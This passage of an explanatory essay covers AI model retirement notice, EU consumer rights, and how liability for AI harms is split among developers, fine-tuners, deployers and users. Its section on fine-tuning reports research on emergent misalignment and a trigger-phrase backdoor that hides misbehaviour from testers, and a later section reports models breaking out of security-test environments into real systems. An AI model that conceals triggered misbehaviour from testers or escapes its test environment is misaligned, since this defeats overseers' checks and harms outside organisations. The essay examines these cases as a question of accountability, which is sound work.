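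People that attached to a companion may not be typical of chatbot users, and removing one feature is different from replacing the whole model. But the findings show why a company can't assume that a more capable replacement makes up for the loss. If it sells an app as a friend or partner, it has encouraged the attachment, and it should take more care in withdrawing the companion than a spreadsheet maker would in withdrawing its product. For example, it could give users a few weeks' warning and let them save their conversations. It need not keep running a companion that is harming them.

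### Fixed versions and notice periods

The clinic can avoid unexpected updates by choosing a fixed version, a model with a dated name (such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06) that the developer promises not to change. A name ending in "latest" can refer to a different model from one month to the next. A fixed version keeps its flaws as well as its strengths, and the clinic can use it only until the developer retires it.

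OpenAI's *Deprecations* promises API customers at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days for publicly released models. These are examples of what customers have received:

| Customers | Model | Announced | Access ends | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
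| ChatGPT consumers | GPT-4o | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 (later restored) | None |
| ChatGPT consumers | GPT-4o | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
| OpenAI API | GPT-5 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 6 months |
| OpenAI API | GPT-4o | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 3 months |
| Anthropic API | Claude 2 | 21 January 2025 | 21 July 2025 | 6 months |
| Anthropic API | Claude Opus 4.5 | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 | 60 days |

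The fourth row is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's policy. GPT-4o appears to be a generally available model, so its API customers should have had six months' notice. Safety or compliance might explain the shorter period, but OpenAI gives no reason in its list of retirements. A company that relies on such an exception should say so, because otherwise customers can't tell an emergency from a broken commitment.

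Anthropic has weakened the terms in its *Model Deprecations*. An older version offered six months' notice and gave each new model a "Guaranteed Available Until" date at least a year after launch. The current version lists a "tentative" retirement date instead, though it still specifies that recent models will be retired no sooner than a year after release. The clinic can plan around either date, but the word "guaranteed" gave it a stronger claim.

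Microsoft, which resells other companies' models, sets a retirement date 18 months after a model's general release. It also reserves the right to retire a model at short notice over a security or compliance problem. Amazon and Google set their own schedules for some of the Claude models they sell, so two clinics that buy the same model from different companies may lose it on different dates.

Other changes can disrupt a tested system even if its model stays available. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned models on the same schedule as the models they came from, and from 6 January 2027 existing customers can't use its self-serve fine-tuning to train replacements. In the API version dated 21 October 2026, Anthropic removed the settings that control random sampling. A clinic that had reduced randomness to make its letters more uniform would have to stay on an earlier API version with an older model,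 or do without the setting.

Permanent access to old models would be expensive. Anthropic says that the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to their number, so a developer that serves five models and has to keep five old ones would face about twice the burden. The company has committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models and hopes to make past ones available again. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* acknowledges that retiring models has downsides for people who value particular ones. The expense seems enough to defeat a claim to permanent access, but it doesn't justify removing a model abruptly.

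Developers can reasonably give businesses longer notice than consumers, since businesses may have their own patients or customers to protect. But consumers have no technical staff to help them adapt, and few read retirement lists. A developer could easily give them a few weeks' notice inside the app.

### The right to leave

Consumers in the EU have some legal protection when a developer changes a model. Article 19 of Directive 2019/770 covers digital services supplied over a period of time. A company may change such a service beyond what is needed to keep it up to the required standard only if the contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it, the consumer pays nothing extra, and the company informs the consumer clearly.

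If the change makes the service worse for the consumer in more than a minor way, the company must also explain it reasonably in advance, in a form the consumer can keep, such as an email. The consumer can then end the contract free of charge within 30 days of receiving the explanation or of the change, whichever is later. This right doesn't apply if the company lets the consumer keep the unchanged service at no extra cost and that service still meets the required standard.

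A novelist in Lyon might have paid for a year of ChatGPT in June 2025 because she liked writing with GPT-4o. When OpenAI removed the model in August, she could argue that the company should have told her in advance. OpenAI could reply that GPT-5 was the better model and that any disadvantage was minor. A court would have to judge the disadvantage objectively, by the nature and purpose of the service, so her fondness for GPT-4o's style might not count for much. If she won, she could cancel and get back what she had paid for the remaining months, but she couldn't make OpenAI restore the model.

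Leaving is a good remedy for someone who can find a similar service elsewhere. It does little for a person attached to one particular companion, and the directive doesn't give the clinic this remedy because it protects only consumers.

### A safety fix that breaks the clinic's letters

Article 19's conditions don't cover changes that a company must make to keep a service up to standard. Such an exception makes moral sense. People who plan around a model have a claim to notice, but that claim is weaker when the behaviour they planned around is dangerous, especially to other people.

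Suppose the developer learns that people have been asking its chatbot how much insulin to take, and that its answers lead to about ten serious overdoses a week. The developer trains the model to recommend asking a doctor instead of giving insulin doses. If it applies the fix everywhere at once, the clinic's letters change too. Of the 200 letters that week, 60 tell patients to ask their doctor about the dose, even though the letters come from their doctor. The nurse has to add the doses by hand. If she overlooks one in twenty, three patients get a letter without a dose.

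The developer can't leave the chatbot as it is for six months while the clinic adapts, because at about ten overdoses a week, that would mean about 260. But the developer can correct the chatbot on Tuesday and let the clinic keep its pinned version for a while, since a nurse there checks every dose against the note.

The developer may not know which API customers have a nurse checking doses, and some may run insulin apps in which nobody does. So it seems best to apply the fix to everyone by default, tell customers the same day, and let those who confirm that a professional reviews each dose return to the old version for, say, 60 days. The clinic can use that time to run its 400 old notes through the repaired model and adjust its instructions. If the developer had promised not to change the old version, it should also give the clinic some credit for the extra work, even though the repair was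 right.

A developer sometimes can't explain a fix fully at first. If it closes a loophole that people use to get dangerous answers, others could learn to exploit the loophole from a detailed notice before the fix reaches every system. The developer can still warn customers that, for example, answers about doses will change on Tuesday, and give the details later.

The clinic's claim is weakest if the fault affects its own letters. Suppose the model occasionally turns "10 units twice a day" into "20 units twice a day", and the nurse has missed some of these errors. The developer should then withdraw the old version immediately, whatever notice it promised, and the clinic should go back to writing letters by hand until it has tested another version. The clinic also needs to know at once what the error looks like and when it began, so that it can search the letters already sent and phone patients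 who may be taking twice their dose.

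## How is responsibility divided among developers, modifiers, deployers and users?

A clinic that buys a model directly from its developer has only one supplier to question when a letter contains a wrong dose. But many AI products pass through several firms, and when something goes wrong, each can often point to something another did.

Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose language model. A publisher (the modifier) fine-tunes the model on its recipe archive to give short, cheerful cooking advice, then sells the modified model to a chain of kitchen shops (the deployer), which puts it in a customer app. Marta (the user) asks the app how to keep garlic in olive oil. The app tells her to leave the jar on the counter for a month and doesn't mention that bacteria can grow there and produce the toxin that causes botulism. Her neighbour Henrik eats some of the garlic and spends five weeks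 in hospital.

### What each party can know and change

| Party | Can find out | Can change |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | How the original model answers food-safety questions, and what other customers report | The original model, and the tools and terms it offers to modifiers |
| Recipe publisher | What its archive contains, and how fine-tuning altered the model's answers | The training examples, and whether to sell the result |
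| Kitchen shops | What customers ask and complain about | Which questions the app answers, and when it refers people elsewhere |
| Marta | Her question, the answer, and any advice she looks up | Whether she follows the answer |

Henrik could find out nothing and change nothing, short of refusing the garlic.

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a firm can't see the rest of the chain. A firm usually knows the companies it deals with directly, and perhaps the ones they deal with, but not much beyond that. The developer may therefore never have heard of the kitchen shops. Cobbe and her co-authors think this makes risk management difficult and perhaps impossible. To assess a risk, someone has to know both how a system was built and what people use it for, and often no single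 firm knows both.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why users may not learn of a system's risks. Firms keep information confidential, a firm may not realise that it has created a risk, and some risks arise only when different firms' technologies interact. Henrik's illness could be an example of the third. The developer's model may have been careful, and the publisher's recipes may have been safe as long as the cook kept the jar in the fridge. Outsiders can't easily reconstruct what happened in such cases, since the business relationships behind AI products remain poorly documented, according to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026).

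How much each party can do depends on how the model is supplied. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, distinguishes systems that a company builds in-house, those it uses through another company's API, and those a supplier builds or fine-tunes for it. A company that builds its own system has the most control and the clearest responsibility. A developer that offers its model through an API keeps the model on its own servers, so it can monitor how customers use the model and correct errors. A developer that hands over the model itself, or only the code for training one, knows and controls much less.

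Brown also describes interviews by David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus with 27 people who work on AI. The interviewees consistently acknowledged that harms occur, but thought that dealing with them was the job of someone else, almost always elsewhere in the chain. If everyone in Henrik's case thought this way, nobody would test the garlic advice.

### Control, cheap prediction or profit

One way to divide responsibility is by control, with each party answering for the parts of the system it can change. The developer would answer for the original model, the publisher for the fine-tuning, and the shops for what they let the app discuss. This seems fair because nobody answers for something they couldn't affect.

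The principle works well when a fault clearly comes from one part, but Cobbe and her co-authors point out that usually no single firm has overall control of a supply chain. The principle also lets firms reduce their responsibility by giving up control. If the shops asked the publisher to remove the setting that blocks questions about preserving food, they would have less control but would hardly be less to blame.

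Another principle places responsibility on whoever could have predicted the problem most cheaply. It adapts the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's argument in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of accidents should fall on the party that can avoid them most cheaply. Suppose 300 firms build products on the developer's model, and each would have to spend £2,000 to find out whether the original model gives dangerous food advice. Together they would spend £600,000, while the developer could run a larger test once for £20,000 and tell all of them the result.

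However, the developer's test wouldn't reveal what the publisher's fine-tuning had changed. The developer would have to test 300 modified models to find out, many of them for uses it doesn't understand, whereas the publisher can test its own for £2,000. So the developer is the cheapest predictor of flaws in the original model, and the publisher is the cheapest predictor of flaws introduced by fine-tuning. Brown divides responsibility in a similar way. He thinks it may be more efficient to deal with a problem at its source if many firms inherit it, while deployers are closer to the situation in which people use the system.

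An American case from 1916 followed much the same reasoning. Buick had sold a car with a defective wheel made by another manufacturer. New York's highest court held that Buick should have tested the parts, since neither the buyer nor the dealer knew much about how the car was made. Like Buick, the publisher sells a finished product that contains someone else's component. But the "ordinary and simple tests" the court described reveal much less about a language model than about a wheel.

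This principle is hard to apply because someone has to work out who could most easily have predicted the harm, usually after it has happened and with incomplete records. A party that can predict a problem may also be unable to fix it. The shops might notice that the app leaves out storage advice, but they can't retrain the model. They can still report the problem or switch off the feature.

Responsibility could also be divided according to profit, on the principle that those who gain from a risk should pay for the harm it causes. An injured person wouldn't need to prove who knew what, and no firm could reduce its share by staying ignorant. But the firm that earns the most may have been the most careful. A developer that gives its model away may earn nothing from a product that injures people, and a corporate group can move its profits to another subsidiary. The principle also doesn't help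 a firm decide which tests to run before any harm occurs.

Each principle suits some duties better than others. The duty to confine a system has to fall on whoever controls it, because nobody else can restrict it. Duties to predict and disclose belong mainly with whoever can easily find out the relevant facts. Profit is most relevant to the duty to answer, especially when everyone took reasonable care and somebody still has to pay for Henrik's treatment.

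### Small changes with broad effects

Dividing responsibility by control assumes that a modifier knows roughly what its changes do. Betley, Tan and colleagues showed in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that this assumption can fail badly. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant supplied code with security holes and didn't mention them. They then asked the model eight open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

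About 20% of the modified model's answers were "misaligned", meaning that they expressed harmful aims or gave malicious advice. Examples included a claim that AI should enslave humans and a suggestion that a bored user take a large dose of sleeping pills. The original GPT-4o never gave such answers to these questions. On a broader set of questions that the researchers chose in advance, the modified model's rate was about 6%.

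The researchers also trained a comparison model on secure code, and it gave no misaligned answers to the eight questions. Neither did a model trained on the same insecure code in examples where users requested it for teaching a security class. So the insecure code alone didn't cause the change. It apparently also mattered that the assistant in the original examples was deceiving its user.

In another version, the model learned to write insecure code only when a message contained a trigger phrase. It gave misaligned answers about half the time when the phrase was present and less than 0.1% of the time when it wasn't. A modifier that tested such a model without knowing the phrase would almost certainly conclude that it was fine.

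A respectable recipe publisher wouldn't train a model on deceptive examples, so these results don't show that ordinary fine-tuning is this dangerous. But harmless data can cause problems too. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on a widely used collection of ordinary requests and helpful answers. Its rate of harmful answers on a test of harmful requests rose from about 5% to over 30%. That model is old, and newer ones may retain their safety training better.

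Before these studies, hardly any modifier could have been expected to check whether code examples had changed a model's views on slavery. Now developers that sell fine-tuning know about the problem and can warn every customer with little effort. Developers that run the fine-tuning on their own servers can also offer a standard test of general behaviour to run before and after. The recipe publisher needs to test more than recipes, and like any modifier it still has to look at the results itself, because only it knows which changes it wanted.

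Repairs can also take little effort. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that further training on about 120 good examples removed the misbehaviour of a model fine-tuned on insecure code. A firm may therefore need much more effort to discover the problem than to correct it.

### How the AI Act divides the work

The European Union's AI Act divides responsibility partly according to who can predict a system's behaviour. Under Article 53, the developer of a general-purpose model must give documentation to firms that want to build AI systems on it. The documentation must enable those firms to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own legal duties. Developers that have signed the Code of Practice normally have 14 days to answer these firms' requests for more information.

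The Act's minimum list includes the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, size, input formats and training data. It doesn't include test results, although developers must put those in separate documentation that the AI Office can request. This seems a poor choice, because the recipe publisher needs to know how often the model gives unsafe food advice far more than it needs to know the model's parameter count. The publisher could argue that it needs the test results to understand the model's limitations, but it wouldn't have to argue this if the list clearly included them. Article 53 also doesn't entitle Marta, or a shop that only uses a finished assistant, to any documentation.

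Article 25 sets out who has the provider's duties for a high-risk system. A cooking assistant isn't high-risk, but if the publisher adapted a general chatbot to choose among applicants for kitchen jobs, the publisher would become the provider of a high-risk system and would have to manage its risks, test it and document it. The same applies to a firm that substantially modifies an existing high-risk system or puts its own name on one. These rules will apply from December 2027, as will the other duties for high-risk systems.

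Cobbe and her co-authors criticised an earlier draft of the Act for this kind of transfer. Under that draft, a firm several steps down the chain could become responsible for how someone else had trained and tested a model, without access to the model or its records. They feared such firms would pretend to comply, while the company that built the technology would have no obligations.

The final Article 25 deals with part of this problem. The original provider must cooperate with the new one, give it the necessary information and provide the technical access it can reasonably expect. Firms that supply components for high-risk systems must generally also agree in writing what information and help they will give. But the original provider doesn't have to cooperate if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. One sentence in its terms may therefore leave a modifier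 with the duties but no help from the provider. The modifier is at fault for ignoring the warning, but the job applicants are not.

A firm that modifies a general-purpose model can also become the legal provider of the modified model. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission suggested that this happens when the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The new provider then has to document only the modification.

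Fine-tuning hardly ever comes close to this threshold. Suppose the original model has 100 billion parameters and its training took $3\times10^{25}$ operations, so the threshold is $10^{25}$. The publisher fine-tunes it on 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word), or 3 million tokens in all. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token:

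$$6\times10^{11}\times(3\times10^{6})=1.8\times10^{18}$$

That is less than one five-millionth of the threshold, yet Betley and colleagues caused broad misbehaviour with the same number of examples. A small firm can check beforehand whether the threshold applies, but it is a very poor guide to whether the model's behaviour has changed. The developer's documentation describes the model as it was before the publisher changed it. It would be better to ask every firm that sells a fine-tuned model to run one general test before and after fine-tuning and pass on the results. This would cost the publisher little and spare it the full duties of a model developer.

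### When anyone can download the model

Some developers publish a model's weights, so anyone can download, examine and change it. Article 53 exempts these developers from most of its documentation duties if their licence is free and open-source and they publish information about the model's structure and use. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk.

Brown argues that open release lets more people inspect a model and find its flaws, but leaves the developer less able to prevent misuse. The developer can prohibit harmful uses in the licence, though it is unclear how well such clauses work. He concludes that the more control developers keep over how people use a model, the more responsibility they should have.

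Taken alone, this would let a developer shed responsibility by publishing the weights, even though the developer chooses to publish them and can't undo it. A developer that learns its model gives dangerous advice about garlic can correct the version on its own servers that week, but not the copies people have already downloaded. It therefore has reason to test more thoroughly before an open release, including testing how the model behaves after the cheap and common modifications that people are bound to make.

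Responsibility for later changes can still pass to modifiers. With the model's weights, the recipe publisher can run more kinds of test than an API customer, and nobody can change the model without the publisher's agreement. If the publisher removes the safety training to make the model more cheerful, it is mainly at fault for the resulting behaviour. The developer should still publish any serious flaw it discovers later. Brown mentions a proposal by Stanford researchers that users report a model's failures the way programmers report software bugs. Under the same proposal, developers would notify everyone who depends on a model when they change or withdraw it, but they can't notify people who downloaded it anonymously.

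### What contracts can and can't move

Firms in the AI supply chain often decide by contract who bears a loss. A usage policy sets out what a customer may not do with a model, and a customer that breaks it may lose its right to seek compensation from the developer. Large developers commonly offer their business customers an indemnity, which is a promise to cover their losses, for copyright claims, but it may not cover injuries from bad advice. A liability cap limits how much one party can recover from another, often to the fees it paid over the previous year.

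Suppose Henrik's treatment and lost earnings come to £200,000 and the kitchen shops pay him. They paid the publisher £30,000 last year, and the publisher paid the developer £8,000. If both contracts cap liability at a year's fees, the most each firm can recover leaves them with these shares:

| Firm | Pays out | Recovers | Bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen shops | £200,000 | £30,000 | £170,000 |
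| Recipe publisher | £30,000 | £8,000 | £22,000 |
| Developer | £8,000 | £0 | £8,000 |

The shops bear 85% of the loss, although they know the least about the model. Their share depends on the size of the fees, not on who controlled the fault or could have predicted it.

The firms could have agreed on better terms, but the weaker ones may have had no chance to negotiate. Cobbe and her co-authors observe that large providers typically offer standard terms, in which they reserve the right to change or withdraw a service and disclaim responsibility for what happens when people use it. They cite the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who noticed in the 1990s that software companies demanded strong property rights in their programs while denying accountability for them as far as possible. Brown suggests that regulators may need to issue guidance on contracts in AI supply chains because of this imbalance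 in bargaining power. A stricter option would be to forbid the most one-sided clauses. The Biden administration's 2023 cybersecurity strategy proposed something like this for software, to stop manufacturers from disclaiming liability by contract.

A usage policy, like a warning to users, is a fairer basis for shifting responsibility if it names a specific danger, such as a model's tendency to leave out storage advice for preserved food.

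Contracts can help divide responsibility between developers and deployers. Brown suggests that a deployer could watch for errors while the developer promises to fix those the deployer reports. An agreement can also entitle the deployer to test results and notice of changes. But a contract binds only the parties to it, and Henrik signed nothing. The EU's new Product Liability Directive also expressly prevents firms from using a contract to limit what they owe an injured person under its rules.

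### An airline and its chatbot

In November 2022, just after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days, but it linked to a page on the same website that ruled out claims after travel. When he asked for the money, the airline refused.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued in effect that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) notes that a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this. The tribunal found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the website less than another. It ordered Air Canada to pay him about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

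Decisions of this tribunal don't bind other courts, but the reasoning is persuasive. The airline controlled its website, could have checked the chatbot's answers against its own rules more cheaply than anyone else, and saved money by using the chatbot. All three principles favour holding the deployer responsible. Moffatt also didn't have to find out who had built the chatbot. If a supplier was at fault, the airline could claim against it afterwards.

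Petrin (2026) finds in *AI Accountability from the Outside In* that courts consistently look at what an organisation did, such as how it designed and controlled a system, rather than whether the AI itself acted wrongly. They haven't always blamed the organisation. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a radio host sued because ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that he was accused of embezzlement. A court in Georgia decided for OpenAI without a trial. Petrin explains that courts have declined to hold developers strictly liable merely for releasing systems they know can make errors, and have considered what warnings the developers gave and what care they took. The journalist had also quickly found out that the story was false. Moffatt, by contrast, believed the airline's chatbot, which the airline had presented as a source of information about its own fares.

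Responsibility can extend beyond the deployer to the company that supplied the system. Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley, who says the software discriminated against him, sued Workday rather than the employers. In July 2024, a federal court in California let him proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated part of their hiring to its software. Petrin cautions that this reasoning relied on anti-discrimination law and may not apply elsewhere.

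### A driver who trusted his car

Users sometimes contribute to harm. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Florida with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, on. He dropped his phone and reached for it while his foot was on the accelerator. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

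In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury decided in August 2025 that the driver, McGee, was 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It valued the losses at about $129 million, making Tesla's share roughly $42.6 million, and ordered the company to pay another $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla blamed the driver alone and said it would appeal.

Control explains why McGee got the larger share, since he was pressing the accelerator and not watching the road. But Tesla controlled where Autopilot would work, and the victims' lawyers argued that the company should have blocked it on roads it wasn't designed for. Tesla also sold the system to many drivers, so it could predict better than any one of them that some would trust the system too much. Under the profit principle, Tesla would have paid for everything, even though the driver made a serious mistake.

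A jury doesn't have to explain how it reached such percentages, so the case provides no formula for dividing blame in later ones. Dividing the blame also doesn't guarantee that victims get their money. If each party owes only its own share and the driver can't pay, the victims lose two thirds of their compensation. The alternative is to let them claim the full amount from either party and leave the two to settle their shares. That protects victims better, but a company that was 33% to blame might end up paying 100%.

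AI agents make the user's share of responsibility harder to judge. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, points out that an agent's developer sets its safeguards and standing instructions, while its user sets the task. Neither fully controls what it does. An agent with a user's credit card might hire people online to do physical jobs who don't know they are helping to commit a crime. Krook would make users strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, and punish those who knowingly bypass an agent's safeguards. Developers would be liable for public harm and systemic risks.

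The rule about safeguards seems right, because a user who disables a protection takes over some of the developer's control. The rule about common knowledge depends on what ordinary people know. Most drivers know that they should watch the road, but far fewer cooks know that garlic stored in oil at room temperature can cause botulism.

### When the tester makes the mistake

A supply chain can include firms that neither build nor sell the product, such as companies that evaluate AI models for developers. In 2026, one of Meta's models broke into a real system during a security test. Meta blamed the way one such company, Irregular, had configured the test. Google confirmed a similar case.

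If Meta's account is right, Irregular controlled the setting that failed and could have checked it more easily than Meta. That makes Irregular responsible for the mistake, but the developer still bears some responsibility. The developer chooses the evaluator, knows more about what its model can do, and benefits from the test. It could ask for proof that the test environment has no route to outside systems before handing over a model that is good at breaking into them. Since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, no developer can claim that such an escape is unthinkable.

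The organisation that the model broke into had no contract with either company. It shouldn't have to wait for them to agree on whose configuration was wrong before learning what happened. Governments may also treat safe testing as the developer's own duty. Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging, among other things, that the company developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. No court has yet decided whether that is true.

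### Who should pay for the garlic?

Suppose an investigation into Henrik's illness finds the following:

- The original model warned about botulism in 98 of 100 test questions about garlic in oil. After the fine-tuning, it did so in 61.
- The publisher had cut storage advice from its recipes to keep the answers short. It tested whether the recipes worked but not whether they were safe.
- The developer's guide mentioned that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, but the developer offered no test for this.
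- The shops received two complaints about missing storage advice in March and didn't pass them on.
- The app displayed "Answers may be wrong" under every reply.

If responsibility follows control, the publisher bears most of it, because it chose the examples that made the warnings disappear. The shops bear some, since they could have blocked questions about preserving food. The developer had little control over this change, unless the fine-tuning ran on its servers. Marta decided what to serve, but she didn't know there was a risk to consider.

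The publisher was also the party that could most easily have predicted the problem. It could have asked the model the same 100 questions before and after the fine-tuning and seen the number of warnings fall. The shops already had two complaints and only needed to forward them. Marta could have looked up the danger in a minute, but nothing in the answer suggested that she should.

The profit principle divides Henrik's £200,000 differently, in proportion to what each party earns from the app. If the app earns the shops £70,000 a year, the publisher £20,000 and the developer £10,000, the shops pay £140,000, the developer pays £20,000, and the publisher, which caused most of the problem, pays £40,000.

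It is probably best to decide what Henrik can claim separately from how the firms share the cost. He should be able to claim the whole £200,000 from the shops, which are easiest for him to find, or from the publisher if the shops can't pay. The publisher should then bear most of the loss, and the shops a smaller part for ignoring the complaints. The caps in their contracts would prevent this by leaving the shops to bear £170,000 of the loss, so the shops have good reason to negotiate a higher cap or buy insurance. The developer should add a before-and-after safety test to its fine-tuning service, whether or not it pays anything.

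The division would be different if the original model had already left out the warning in 40 of 100 answers and the developer had never checked. The developer should then pay most of the bill, because it could have run a single £20,000 test and warned all 300 firms.
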